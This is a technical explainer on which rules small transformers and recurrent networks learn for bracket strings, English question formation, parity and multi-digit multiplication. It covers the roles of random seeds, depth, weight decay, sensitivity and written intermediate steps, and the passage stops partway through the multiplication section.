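To measure how often the random seed determines which rule a network learns, researchers need many training runs on a task whose competing rules they know in advance. Two such tasks are judging strings of brackets and turning English statements into questions. In each, a linear rule, which uses only counts or word order, competes with a hierarchical rule, which depends on how the parts nest.

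### The bracket task

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The counting rule returns true if a string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are

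counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string)(() separates them.

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Balance, o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule returns true. The balance falls to −1 at the third symbol, which closes a bracket that was never opened, so the nesting rule returns false.

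Half of the training strings were properly nested, so the nesting rule and the counting rule both return true for them. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so both rules return false. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings of a kind absent from the training data, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a network that follows it gets 100% and one that follows the counting rule gets 0%.

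They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They trained each of the 18 configurations 15 times, once for each combination of five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training.

### Three clusters of behaviour

Of the same 270 networks, 66 labelled every improperly ordered string true, as the counting rule does. Another 28 agreed with the nesting rule on at least 90% of these strings, though only three agreed on all of them. A further 18 matched neither rule and gave almost identical answers, returning true if the first symbol was an opening bracket and false if it was a closing one.

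This first-symbol heuristic scores about 55% on the test because it correctly rejects the strings that begin with a closing bracket. Half of all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets begin that way. Among strings with ten pairs, one in eleven is properly nested, and all of those begin with an opening bracket. The test leaves them out, which raises the share that begins with a closing bracket from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (10/11) = 55%.

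Li and colleagues take the clusters as evidence that a network either follows a rule or does not, with little in between. Their results support this only in part. They count a network as settled if its score stays at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all of the remaining training, and 53% of the networks settled. Adding the 18 first-symbol networks brings the share to about 60%. The rest either scored in between or were still changing late in training.

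### Depth, weight decay and a leftover circuit

The number of layers and the weight decay had the most influence on which rule a run learned, while the number of attention heads had no detectable effect.

| Layers | Behaviour on improperly ordered strings | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counting or the first-symbol heuristic, never nesting | Towards counting: all 60 runs with weight decay learned it |
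| 2 | Mostly closer to nesting, with 2% of runs close to counting | Towards nesting |
| 3 | Widely spread, with the largest group close to counting | Towards counting |

The nesting rule naturally takes two stages, which may explain why one-layer networks never learned it. A network can first work out the balance at every position and then check whether any balance is negative. One layer of attention can do the first stage by averaging the symbols up to each position, and a second layer can collect the results at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. In a one-layer network, the end position can collect only the raw symbols. One layer may still be able to express the rule for strings of at most 40 brackets without training ever finding it. The difference between what a network can express and what training finds matters even more for parity.

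The same weight decay moved two-layer networks towards nesting and the others towards counting. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, as researchers often expect, then neither rule is the simpler one at every depth. Weight decay also made runs with the same settings behave more alike.

The first-symbol heuristic appeared only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, in 18 of 30 runs. It gives the right answer for all the nested training strings and half of the others, or 75% overall, so it is useful early in training, but a network with 99% accuracy cannot be relying on it alone. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from a leftover circuit, a part of the network that helped early on and that later learning overrides only on familiar strings. Weight decay would remove such a circuit by shrinking weights that no longer reduce the loss. Many one-layer networks that ended up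 counting had passed through a stage with a score of about 55%, which also supports this explanation. The evidence is indirect, since Li and colleagues could check answers to individual strings at only five saved points in each run.

The behaviour of these networks can also be described more simply by one rule, "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the first is an opening bracket". This rule labels every training string correctly. All the test strings have equal numbers of each bracket, so on them it gives the same answers as the first-symbol heuristic. A network could therefore apply this rule everywhere, with the leftover circuit checking the first bracket.

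Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with a separate memory, on the same strings. All scored above 60% on the improperly ordered strings, and none learned to count. The LSTMs had about 250,000 weights, compared with 53,000 to 153,000 in the transformers, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference. LSTMs also show the opposite preference when forming English questions.

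### Turning statements into questions

The second task comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. "The dogs do sleep" becomes the question "Do the dogs sleep?", and two rules could explain the change. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The dogs that don't bark do sleep", the hierarchical rule gives "Do the dogs that don't bark sleep?", while the linear rule gives "Don't the dogs that bark do sleep?" Children learn the hierarchical rule. Noam Chomsky argued that they rarely hear sentences that would rule out the linear one, and inferred that people have an innate preference for hierarchical rules. Others dispute how rare such sentences are.

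McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested whether recurrent networks have this preference in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* A marker at the end of each statement indicated whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question. In training, statements like the one about barking dogs appeared only with the copy marker. They mainly measured how often the first word of the network's question followed the hierarchical rule, using sentences where the two rules give different first words.

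The median over 100 runs ranged from 1% to 78%, depending on the type of recurrent network and attention. In one design with a median of 64%, individual runs ranged from 17% to 90%. An LSTM's memory can hold numbers of any size, and the small change of limiting them to a fixed range raised its median from 5% to 43%, possibly because unlimited values make it easier to count words and so keep track of which auxiliary comes first.

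None of these recurrent networks used the hierarchical rule in a second task, changing the tense of a sentence. In "The dog near the cats barked", the present-tense verb should agree with "dog", but the linear rule makes it agree with "cats", the nearest noun. Only the design that processed each sentence along its correct grammatical tree used the hierarchical rule in both tasks, with medians of 99% and 94%. With incorrect trees, the medians fell to 5% and 7%. McCoy and colleagues also trained the tree-shaped networks on data that explicitly supported the linear rule, and the networks learned it easily, so the tree structure had created a preference for the hierarchical rule without making the linear rule impossible to learn.

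*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers seemed to prefer linear rules. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually stop when accuracy on familiar sentences no longer improves. At that point, average accuracy on sentences that separate the linear and hierarchical rules was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense, but with much longer training it reached about 80%. Among networks with two to ten layers, those of medium depth learned the hierarchical rule most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The bracket task showed a similar pattern over a smaller range, with two-layer networks favouring nesting more than one-layer or three-layer networks did.

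A change of architecture can strengthen the hierarchical preference without supplying any trees. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, replaced the attention in one layer of a transformer with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested clauses, because the clause that opened last has to close first. The transformer with their best-performing stack, which can keep several analyses of a sentence open at once, produced the entire correct question 32% of the time on average over five runs. Most earlier networks had almost never done so. It still preferred the linear rule in a version of the tense task. Ordinary transformers preferred the hierarchical rule for German questions.

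### Training data and runs that never settle

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the transformer fixed and varied whether the sentences it had to copy were centre-embedded or right-branching. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "The dogs that don't bark do sleep", a clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as "The dogs do chase the cat that doesn't run", the extra clause comes at the end. Copying either kind does not show which auxiliary a question should begin with, so both rules still fit all the training data.

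The copied sentences nevertheless influenced which rule the networks learned for questions. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no centre-embedded sentences, but the runs strongly favoured it when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. The networks learned to predict every next word, including verbs that must agree with their subjects. In right-branching sentences, the subject is close to its verb and word order is usually enough to predict the verb's form. In centre-embedded sentences, tracking which clause each verb belongs to helps, and the network can then use the same information to form questions. Qin and colleagues cite a finding from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) that transformers adopt the hierarchical rule only when trained to predict the next word. This fits the explanation, because that objective covers the words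 of the original statement as well as the question.

With a mixture of both kinds of sentence, some runs never settled on a rule. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect, but accuracy on the separating sentences kept rising and falling. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average change from one saved checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where Accₜ is the accuracy on separating sentences at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. They saved one every 2,000 steps, which gives 150 in a run of 300,000 steps. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points. A run that alternates between 30% and 70% has a total variation of about 40 points.

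In all five mixtures that Qin and colleagues compared, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, so each applied one of the two rules consistently. Less stable runs tended to end in between, and they were more common when neither kind of sentence dominated. Qin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of sentence favour competing rules and that training stabilises only once one rule prevails. This explains why unstable runs are more common with some mixtures, but not why training on the same data stabilises with one seed and not with another.

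A network can have a low total variation without having learned a general rule, because a network that always scores 60% would have a total variation of zero. Some runs were stable without learning a general rule when the copied sentences had too few different grammatical structures. Every run in this experiment used 50,000 copied sentences, all centre-embedded.

- With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to sentences similar to those they had copied. On very different ones, they did no better than guessing.
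- With 5 to 20 structures, training was often unstable.
- With at least 50 structures, the networks reliably adopted the hierarchical rule.

More sentences with the same few structures would therefore probably not have helped.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Engineers often lack test inputs that separate the possible rules, so it would be useful to predict which rule a network has learned from how it processes familiar inputs. Li and colleagues tried this with the attention weights at the end of each bracket string. They looked for heads that separate positions with a negative balance from the rest. In `)(()`, only the third position has a negative balance, so such a head would give that position either the most weight or the least. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

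Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the improperly ordered strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule this often had no qualifying head. When the predictor had seen other runs with the same settings, depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted the rule with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for qualifying heads. When it had not seen the combination of depth and weight decay, the settings predicted the rule little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the heads.

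In the English experiment, the settings cannot help predict which rule a network learned, because the 79 six-layer transformers that Li and colleagues analysed differed essentially only in their seeds. Fifty-nine of them had an attention head that, just before the question begins, places more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that about 45 of these 59 networks and 8 of the other 20 followed the hierarchical rule. Such a head is a useful sign of the rule, but a much less reliable one than in the bracket task.

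Heads can predict a rule without being the parts that carry it out. Li and colleagues disabled the predictive heads in the English networks by spreading their attention evenly over all available positions. Average accuracy on separating sentences changed by less than one percentage point, so the networks kept the rule without those heads.

In the bracket networks, the effect depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more weight to positions with a negative balance. Others, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, did so only if the balance at the end of the string was also negative, and otherwise favoured positions where the balance was not negative. Evening out all the attention in a network made it follow the nesting rule less if it had a head that always favoured negative balances, and more if it had a sign-matching head. Networks with sign-matching heads were therefore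 more likely to follow the nesting rule even though those heads interfered with it.

That result depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, disabling attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. On the unfamiliar strings, a quarter of the sign-matching heads had switched to picking out negative balances. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test on familiar data would have missed most of these effects.

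### What a claim about the learned rule has to specify

The statement that transformers learn to count brackets, or to form questions by word order, is incomplete as it stands. It needs to specify the depth, the weight decay, the length of training, the training data, and the share of runs that learned the rule. The last of these requires more runs than many studies report. If n independent runs all learn the same rule, the share p of runs that would learn something else could still be as large as the solution of

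(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

at the usual 95% confidence level. For five runs this is 45%, for 15 runs 18%, and for 50 runs about 6%. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) describes a case where the exception mattered. One of 48 language models fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical formed a cluster of its own, and it did better than all the others on out-of-distribution sentences. Five runs would have had only about a 10% chance of including a result that rare.

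An average over runs can also hide what individual networks do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks failed at any width, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on. Above a minimum size, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network per size could mistake this for an ability that suddenly appears at a certain size.

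Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. In each of 80 runs, they reset the last attention layer and output layer to random weights, then continued training on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the rest did at least as well as guessing. Every run of a model three times as large scored about as well as guessing or better. Larger models may therefore vary less, although these runs shared most of their starting weights.

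Such differences are hard to see in ordinary test accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared up to 60,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Some scored over one percentage point higher than others on the test set but were no more accurate on new images from the same source. Differences between runs can be much more consistent on out-of-distribution inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained networks to judge whether two shapes are the same, using five seeds that changed only the order of the training images. In the two setups that generalised best, one or two of the five runs did substantially worse than the others on all three out-of-distribution test sets.

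## Parity: a function transformers can express but rarely learn

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute it with a single bit of memory, which it flips at every 1. Transformers can compute it too, but training rarely finds weights that work on long strings. Theorists can analyse parity in unusual detail, so it is a useful example for studying why training may fail to find a function that the architecture can express.

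### Sensitivity

For a given input, some single-bit flips change a function's output and others do not. The function's sensitivity is the number of flips that do, averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits:

s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of single-bit flips of x that change f(x)).

On three bits, flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 3. Copying the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, because only that bit matters. For majority vote, no single flip changes the result on 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips change it on each of the other six inputs, so the average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5.

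| Function | 3 bits | 101 bits | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 101 | n |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 8 | √n |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | none |

Majority is far less sensitive than parity because flipping one bit changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) reports from earlier experiments that transformers learn majority and copying one bit well but have persistent trouble with parity.

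### How little the gradient reveals about a hidden subset

One obstacle affects every kind of network. Suppose that the label is the parity of some subset S of the bits, and the learner has to find out which subset from random inputs and their labels. If +1 stands for a 0 and −1 for a 1, the parity is a product:

χ_S(x) = ∏ᵢ∈S xᵢ.

There are 2ⁿ possible subsets. For two different subsets S and T, multiplying χ_S by χ_T gives the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of them. That product is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. The parities are therefore orthogonal, and Bessel's inequality applies to any fixed function g:

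Σ_S (E[g(x) χ_S(x)])² ≤ E[g(x)²],

where E is the average over all inputs. No function can correlate strongly with many parities at once. Averaged over the 2ⁿ subsets, the squared correlation is at most E[g(x)²]/2ⁿ.

The gradient contains exactly this kind of correlation. If the network's output is p(x) and the loss is ½(p(x) − χ_S(x))², the gradient with respect to a weight w is

E[p(x) ∂p/∂w] − E[χ_S(x) ∂p/∂w].

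Only the second term depends on S, and it is the correlation of the parity with a fixed function, ∂p/∂w. The average squared size of this term, summed over all the weights, is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The part of the gradient that depends on S is therefore typically no larger than G/33,000 with 30 bits, and about G/10¹⁵ with 100 bits. For any given weights, the gradient is almost the same for nearly every subset, so it cannot guide training towards the right one. More data of the same kind would not help, because the calculation already averages over every possible input.

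Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, put the argument in this form. They credit the idea to earlier research on statistical queries, which studies algorithms that receive only approximate averages over the data. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units per input bit, enough to compute the parity of any subset of the bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did not beat guessing within a reasonable time.

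### When the argument applies

The argument depends on there being many possible subsets. If S is restricted to exactly three of 30 bits, there are only 4,060 candidates, and the gradient carries far more information about each. If S contains 15 of the 30 bits, there are about 155 million. The argument also depends on uniformly random inputs. If each bit were 1 only 10% of the time, the parities of two subsets that differ by one bit would have a correlation of 0.8 instead of zero.

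*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) points out that a small difference between gradients only makes training perform about equally well whichever subset is correct. To prove that training fails, one must also show that guessing a subset gives a high error, as it does for parities.

Limited precision is another condition, because with exact arithmetic even a tiny difference between two gradients would identify the subset. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that gradient descent with large batches and modest noise cannot learn random parities efficiently from any starting weights. They also proved that SGD on one example at a time can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The network and its starting weights must be designed to emulate such an algorithm,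 so this isn't a practical training method, but it rules out the general claim that SGD cannot learn parity.

Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, can find the hidden subset quickly. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if not. The input 110 with parity 1 then gives the equation s₁ + s₂ = 1, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. For 30 bits, about 40 random examples almost always give enough equations to determine the subset, although averaging over many examples hides it.

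The parity of all the bits is a different problem because there is no subset to find. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found that whether a two-layer ReLU network learns it depends on the starting weights. If each starting weight in the hidden layer is +1 or −1 at random, training reaches perfect accuracy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. If the starting weights are normally distributed, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. This negative result applies to one loss, which rewards correlation between output and label.

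An example with four bits shows why this works. A hidden unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, where every weight and input is ±1. The sum is 4 when every weight matches its input, and each mismatch lowers it by 2 and reverses the parity. Sums of 4, 0 and −4 therefore have one parity, and sums of 2 and −2 have the other. The hidden layer already contains the information needed to determine the parity, so training only has to adjust the output weights. Normally distributed weights blur this pattern, but Abbe and colleagues proved that learning still works when the blur is small, up to a standard deviation proportional to 1/n.

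### Sharp minima in transformers

Researchers usually train transformers on the parity of all the bits, so the argument about hidden subsets does not explain the difficulty. Hahn and Rofin trace the difficulty to how attention combines information.

The output of an attention head is a weighted average. If the head attends equally to four bits, the average is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, depending on how many are 1s. The rest of the network has to turn these values into 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. With 100 bits, neighbouring averages are 0.01 apart, and the output has to alternate 100 times. The network must amplify these differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation.

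Layer normalisation divides a vector by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of its entries and ε is a small constant that can be zero. If the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny and the differences between them become large. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak used this effect to hand-design weights that compute parity, but could not find such weights by training.

Hahn and Rofin prove that some form of amplification is unavoidable:

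C · E[B²] ≥ s(f)/√(n log n) − H/n.

B combines each layer's largest amplification by layer normalisation, H is the number of attention heads, and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, s(f) = n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. For majority and for copying one bit, it does not grow. Computing parity on longer strings therefore requires ever larger weights or stronger amplification.

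Strong amplification makes the solution fragile. If the entries of a vector have a standard deviation of 0.01, layer normalisation enlarges their differences a hundredfold. A small change to the weights that adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces that factor to about 10, so flipping a bit has only a tenth of its former effect.

In the main theorem, sharpness is the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance ρ in a random direction. For a function with outputs ±1, the sharpness on long enough inputs is at least about s(f)/n, however small ρ is. For parity, s(f)/n is 1, which equals the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority and for copying one bit, s(f)/n tends to zero, so the theorem does not require a sharp minimum. The theorem assumes that the vector at each position has more than 12 times as many entries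 as the network has layers, which is normal for language models.

A solution this sharp is a poor basis for length generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Even if some weights compute parity at every length, training only gets close to them. The remaining error may be harmless at the training lengths, but the theorem implies that the network will fail on long enough strings. The proof also shows that highly sensitive transformers fill only a small volume of weight space, so the function prior gives them little probability.

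Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, using ten different initialisations for each function and length, and kept only the runs that learned their function. The sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower for majority and for copying one bit, and barely rose with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped exactly when the loss fell to zero.

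They also tested which function a transformer learns when several fit the training data. They drew random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when there were fewer training examples. They then trained new transformers on the complete tables of both the true and the learned functions, and the less sensitive function of each pair also had the flatter minimum.

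The theorem describes the shape of the loss, so concluding that training will avoid parity requires the further assumption that gradient methods tend towards flatter minima. There is evidence for this assumption but no general proof. The theorem also concerns the limit of very long inputs, and it covers only transformers without a causal mask, whereas language models have one.

### Curvature and the number of bits

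In a follow-up, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) look instead for functions with flat solutions. They consider targets that are sums of ω parities, each over D bits. They design a small transformer for such a target and calculate its total curvature, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. This curvature is at most of order ωD³, so increasing D from 2 to 20 raises the limit a thousandfold. The limit rises because the alternating pattern described above becomes steeper as D grows.

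They then assume a learner that fits the data with weights at least as small and as flat as the designed ones, and derive a bound on its error. Trained networks easily met this assumption, with curvature and weight size about a hundred times lower than in the design. The difference between training and test error grew faster than linearly with D, as the bound predicted. Training took many times longer at D = 5 than at lower values and did not converge at higher ones.

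The bound is useful only when it includes a measured term. In one case with 8,192 training examples, the version with a measured term gave a meaningful guarantee, while the purely mathematical version would have needed about two billion examples. Because the result is an upper limit on curvature, it can show that parities of few bits have flat solutions, but showing that parities of many bits do not requires a lower limit such as Hahn and Rofin's.

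### Expressible and reachable parities

Whether a network learns parity in training depends on much more than whether its architecture can express it. In every row of the table below, some setting of the weights computes parity.

| Network and task | Outcome of training |
|---|---|
| Two layers, hidden subset of about 30 bits | No better than guessing |
| Two layers, all bits, starting weights of ±1 | Perfect accuracy |
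| Two layers, all bits, normally distributed starting weights | No better than guessing |
| Transformer, all bits, one fixed length of up to 30 | Success in at least some runs |
| Transformer, strings longer than in training | Failure |
| Recurrent network, strings longer than in training | Success |

The rows on two-layer networks with all the bits differ only in the starting weights, so "reachable" describes a complete training setup, not an architecture. The last two rows differ in architecture. A recurrent network can store the parity of the bits it has read so far and update it with the same simple step for each new bit. According to Hahn and Rofin, recurrent networks learn parity easily and handle longer strings correctly. None of these differences could have been predicted just from knowing that transformers can express parity.

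### Longer inputs and short programs

Sensitivity does not explain every failure on longer inputs. Copying a sequence has low sensitivity because each output symbol depends on only one input symbol, yet the standard transformer that Teney and colleagues tested failed to copy longer inputs. A different position encoding helped, so the difficulty was probably in finding the right symbol to copy.

A broader conjecture is that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a transformer-like language solves the task. Its formal version uses a language called C-RASP. The basic operation is #[condition], which counts the positions so far where a condition holds. A program can add these counts, multiply them by constants, compare the results and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Majority is #[1] > #[0]. The nesting rule for brackets is also short:

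#[(] = #[)] and #[ #[)] > #[(] ] = 0.

The second part counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones and checks that the count is zero. C-RASP has no operation that tests whether a count is even, and no C-RASP program computes parity for inputs of every length.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) tests the conjecture on regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. It gives a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can define a given regular language. One example compares the strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with the strings built from ab and aabb. The two sets look almost alike, but transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters generalised very differently on them when tested on strings of up to 150. Across a broad set of languages,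 C-RASP predicted success and failure better than earlier classifications.

The conjecture also accounts for a failure that sensitivity does not explain. A flip-flop is a memory that returns the most recent a or b in a string and ignores all other symbols. Its sensitivity is low because usually only the last few symbols of a random string affect the answer. But C-RASP cannot express a flip-flop, and transformers fail to generalise to longer flip-flop strings.

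Transformers fail to generalise on a limited form of parity, the set of strings that have an even number of 1s and at most 50 of them. This is an apparent counterexample to the conjecture, which predicts that they should generalise because C-RASP can define the set by listing the cases #[1] = 0, #[1] = 2 and so on up to #[1] = 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the amount of training data needed. The list of cases grows in proportion to the maximum number of 1s, k, whereas the program #[1] > k needs only the binary digits of k. From the length of each program, they derive a number of training strings that is enough to identify it, which is exponential in k for the limited parity and polynomial in k for the threshold. In their experiments, thresholds generalised to longer strings much better than limited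 parities did.

The required strings can be very long even for a short program. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives the example #[a] = n over an alphabet whose only letter is a. When n = 1,000, writing n takes ten binary digits, but the only string that satisfies the program has 1,000 letters. Zetzsche and colleagues show that such strings can be highly repetitive, so a learner needs to see far fewer of them than earlier bounds suggested. Their bounds cover two restricted versions of C-RASP. For the full language, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the length of the program.

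These bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove that limited parity needs exponentially many examples. They also mean that the conjecture can be tested only if its predictions specify the amount of data, because otherwise any failure could be attributed to too little data.

### Writing out intermediate steps

Transformers learn parity well if they write out intermediate results, often called a scratchpad or chain of thought. For the string 101101, the model writes the parity of the bits read so far:

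| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last entry is the answer, 0, since the string has four 1s. To write the entry at position 4, the model needs only the previous entry, 0, and the fourth bit, 1. Each step therefore has a sensitivity of 2 at any length, while computing the answer directly from this string has a sensitivity of 6. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step also doesn't grow with length for any other machine with a fixed number of states, since each step depends only on the current state and the next symbol. When they trained a transformer to write running parities, the sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

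Written steps also help when the model isn't told which bits are relevant. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example with four relevant bits out of eight. The model multiplies the relevant bits, written as ±1, in two pairs and then multiplies the two results. With 15 relevant bits out of 30, a learner without steps has to find the right subset among about 155 million. With steps, it needs 14 multiplications, and for each it has to find the right pair among at most 903 pairs of bits and earlier results. Finding each pair by gradient descent is much easier, provided that the training data contain the correct intermediate results.

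A drawback of writing out steps is that errors can accumulate. If each step is wrong 0.1% of the time, a chain of 100 steps could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Lintilhac and Shaikh's upper bound on the error likewise grows only linearly with the length of the string when the model writes steps, but exponentially when it doesn't. Comparing upper bounds alone does not prove that learning without steps must fail.

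A model may need the written steps only during training. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity with written steps, then give the answer directly once a curriculum has removed the steps one by one from the left. Learning this task directly is computationally hard, so the curriculum lets training reach a solution that the architecture could already express. The proof replaces the softmax in attention with a simpler linear form. It also covers only inputs of a fixed size, so it does not solve the problem of generalising to longer strings.

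*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model to compute parity without written intermediate results. The model predicts the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, and at each stage it passes a vector it generates to the next. Attention concentrates on the most recent vector, which the model combines with one new bit. In experiments on subset parities, this worked much better than the same sequence of tasks without the vectors. The curriculum must still provide the correct parity at every stage, and the theoretical analysis assumes that each vector perfectly encodes the previous parity.

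### Language models that reason in text

A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, but many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next, so the number of successive computations grows with the length of the text. Hahn and Rofin suggest that any parallel, differentiable computation of limited depth may have difficulty with sensitive functions, and that letting the number of steps grow with the input overcomes this. If so, a reasoning model can solve a long parity problem even though each pass is still biased towards functions of low sensitivity. This extrapolates from experiments on small transformers trained on a single task.

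The remedy works only if the model breaks the task into suitable steps. A model that states the answer before explaining it gains nothing, because it has already had to compute the parity in one pass. Even with suitable steps, the model has to find the next bit at each step, which may fail on long inputs for the same reason that copying does.

A rule can have many conditions and still be easier to learn than parity. Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest that an autonomous vehicle's decision could be fragile without intermediate steps if it requires many conditions to hold at once. But a rule that returns 1 only when all of ten bits are 1 has a sensitivity of 20/1,024, or about 0.02, because flipping any single bit leaves the result unchanged on almost every input. By this measure, the rule is far easier than copying one bit. Writing out intermediate steps should matter most for tasks in which small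 changes to the input often change the answer, such as tracking a state through a long series of updates.

The internalisation results also show that training which gradually shortens the written reasoning can leave a model that still gives the right answer but no longer shows the steps. The absence of written steps in such a model's output does not mean that it never learned to compute them.

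## Multi-digit multiplication: training that stalls on the middle digits

Multiplication is another task that a transformer can express but may not learn through ordinary training. It shows where training stops in more detail than parity does, because the answer has several digits and researchers can track each one separately.

### A product column by column

Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ is the last digit of the first factor and a₃ is its first. Long multiplication adds up the products aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, and then adds the carry from the column before:

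tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carryₖ₋₁.

The last digit of the total tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. The columns for 4,736 × 2,859 = 13,540,224 are as follows.

| Column k | Digit products | Their sum | Carry in | Total tₖ | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| 1 | 6×5, 3×9 | 57 | 5 | 62 | 2 |
| 2 | 6×8, 3×5, 7×9 | 126 | 6 | 132 | 2 |
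| 3 | 6×2, 3×8, 7×5, 4×9 | 107 | 13 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 3×2, 7×8, 4×5 | 82 | 12 | 94 | 4 |
| 5 | 7×2, 4×8 | 46 | 9 | 55 | 5 |
| 6 | 4×2 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

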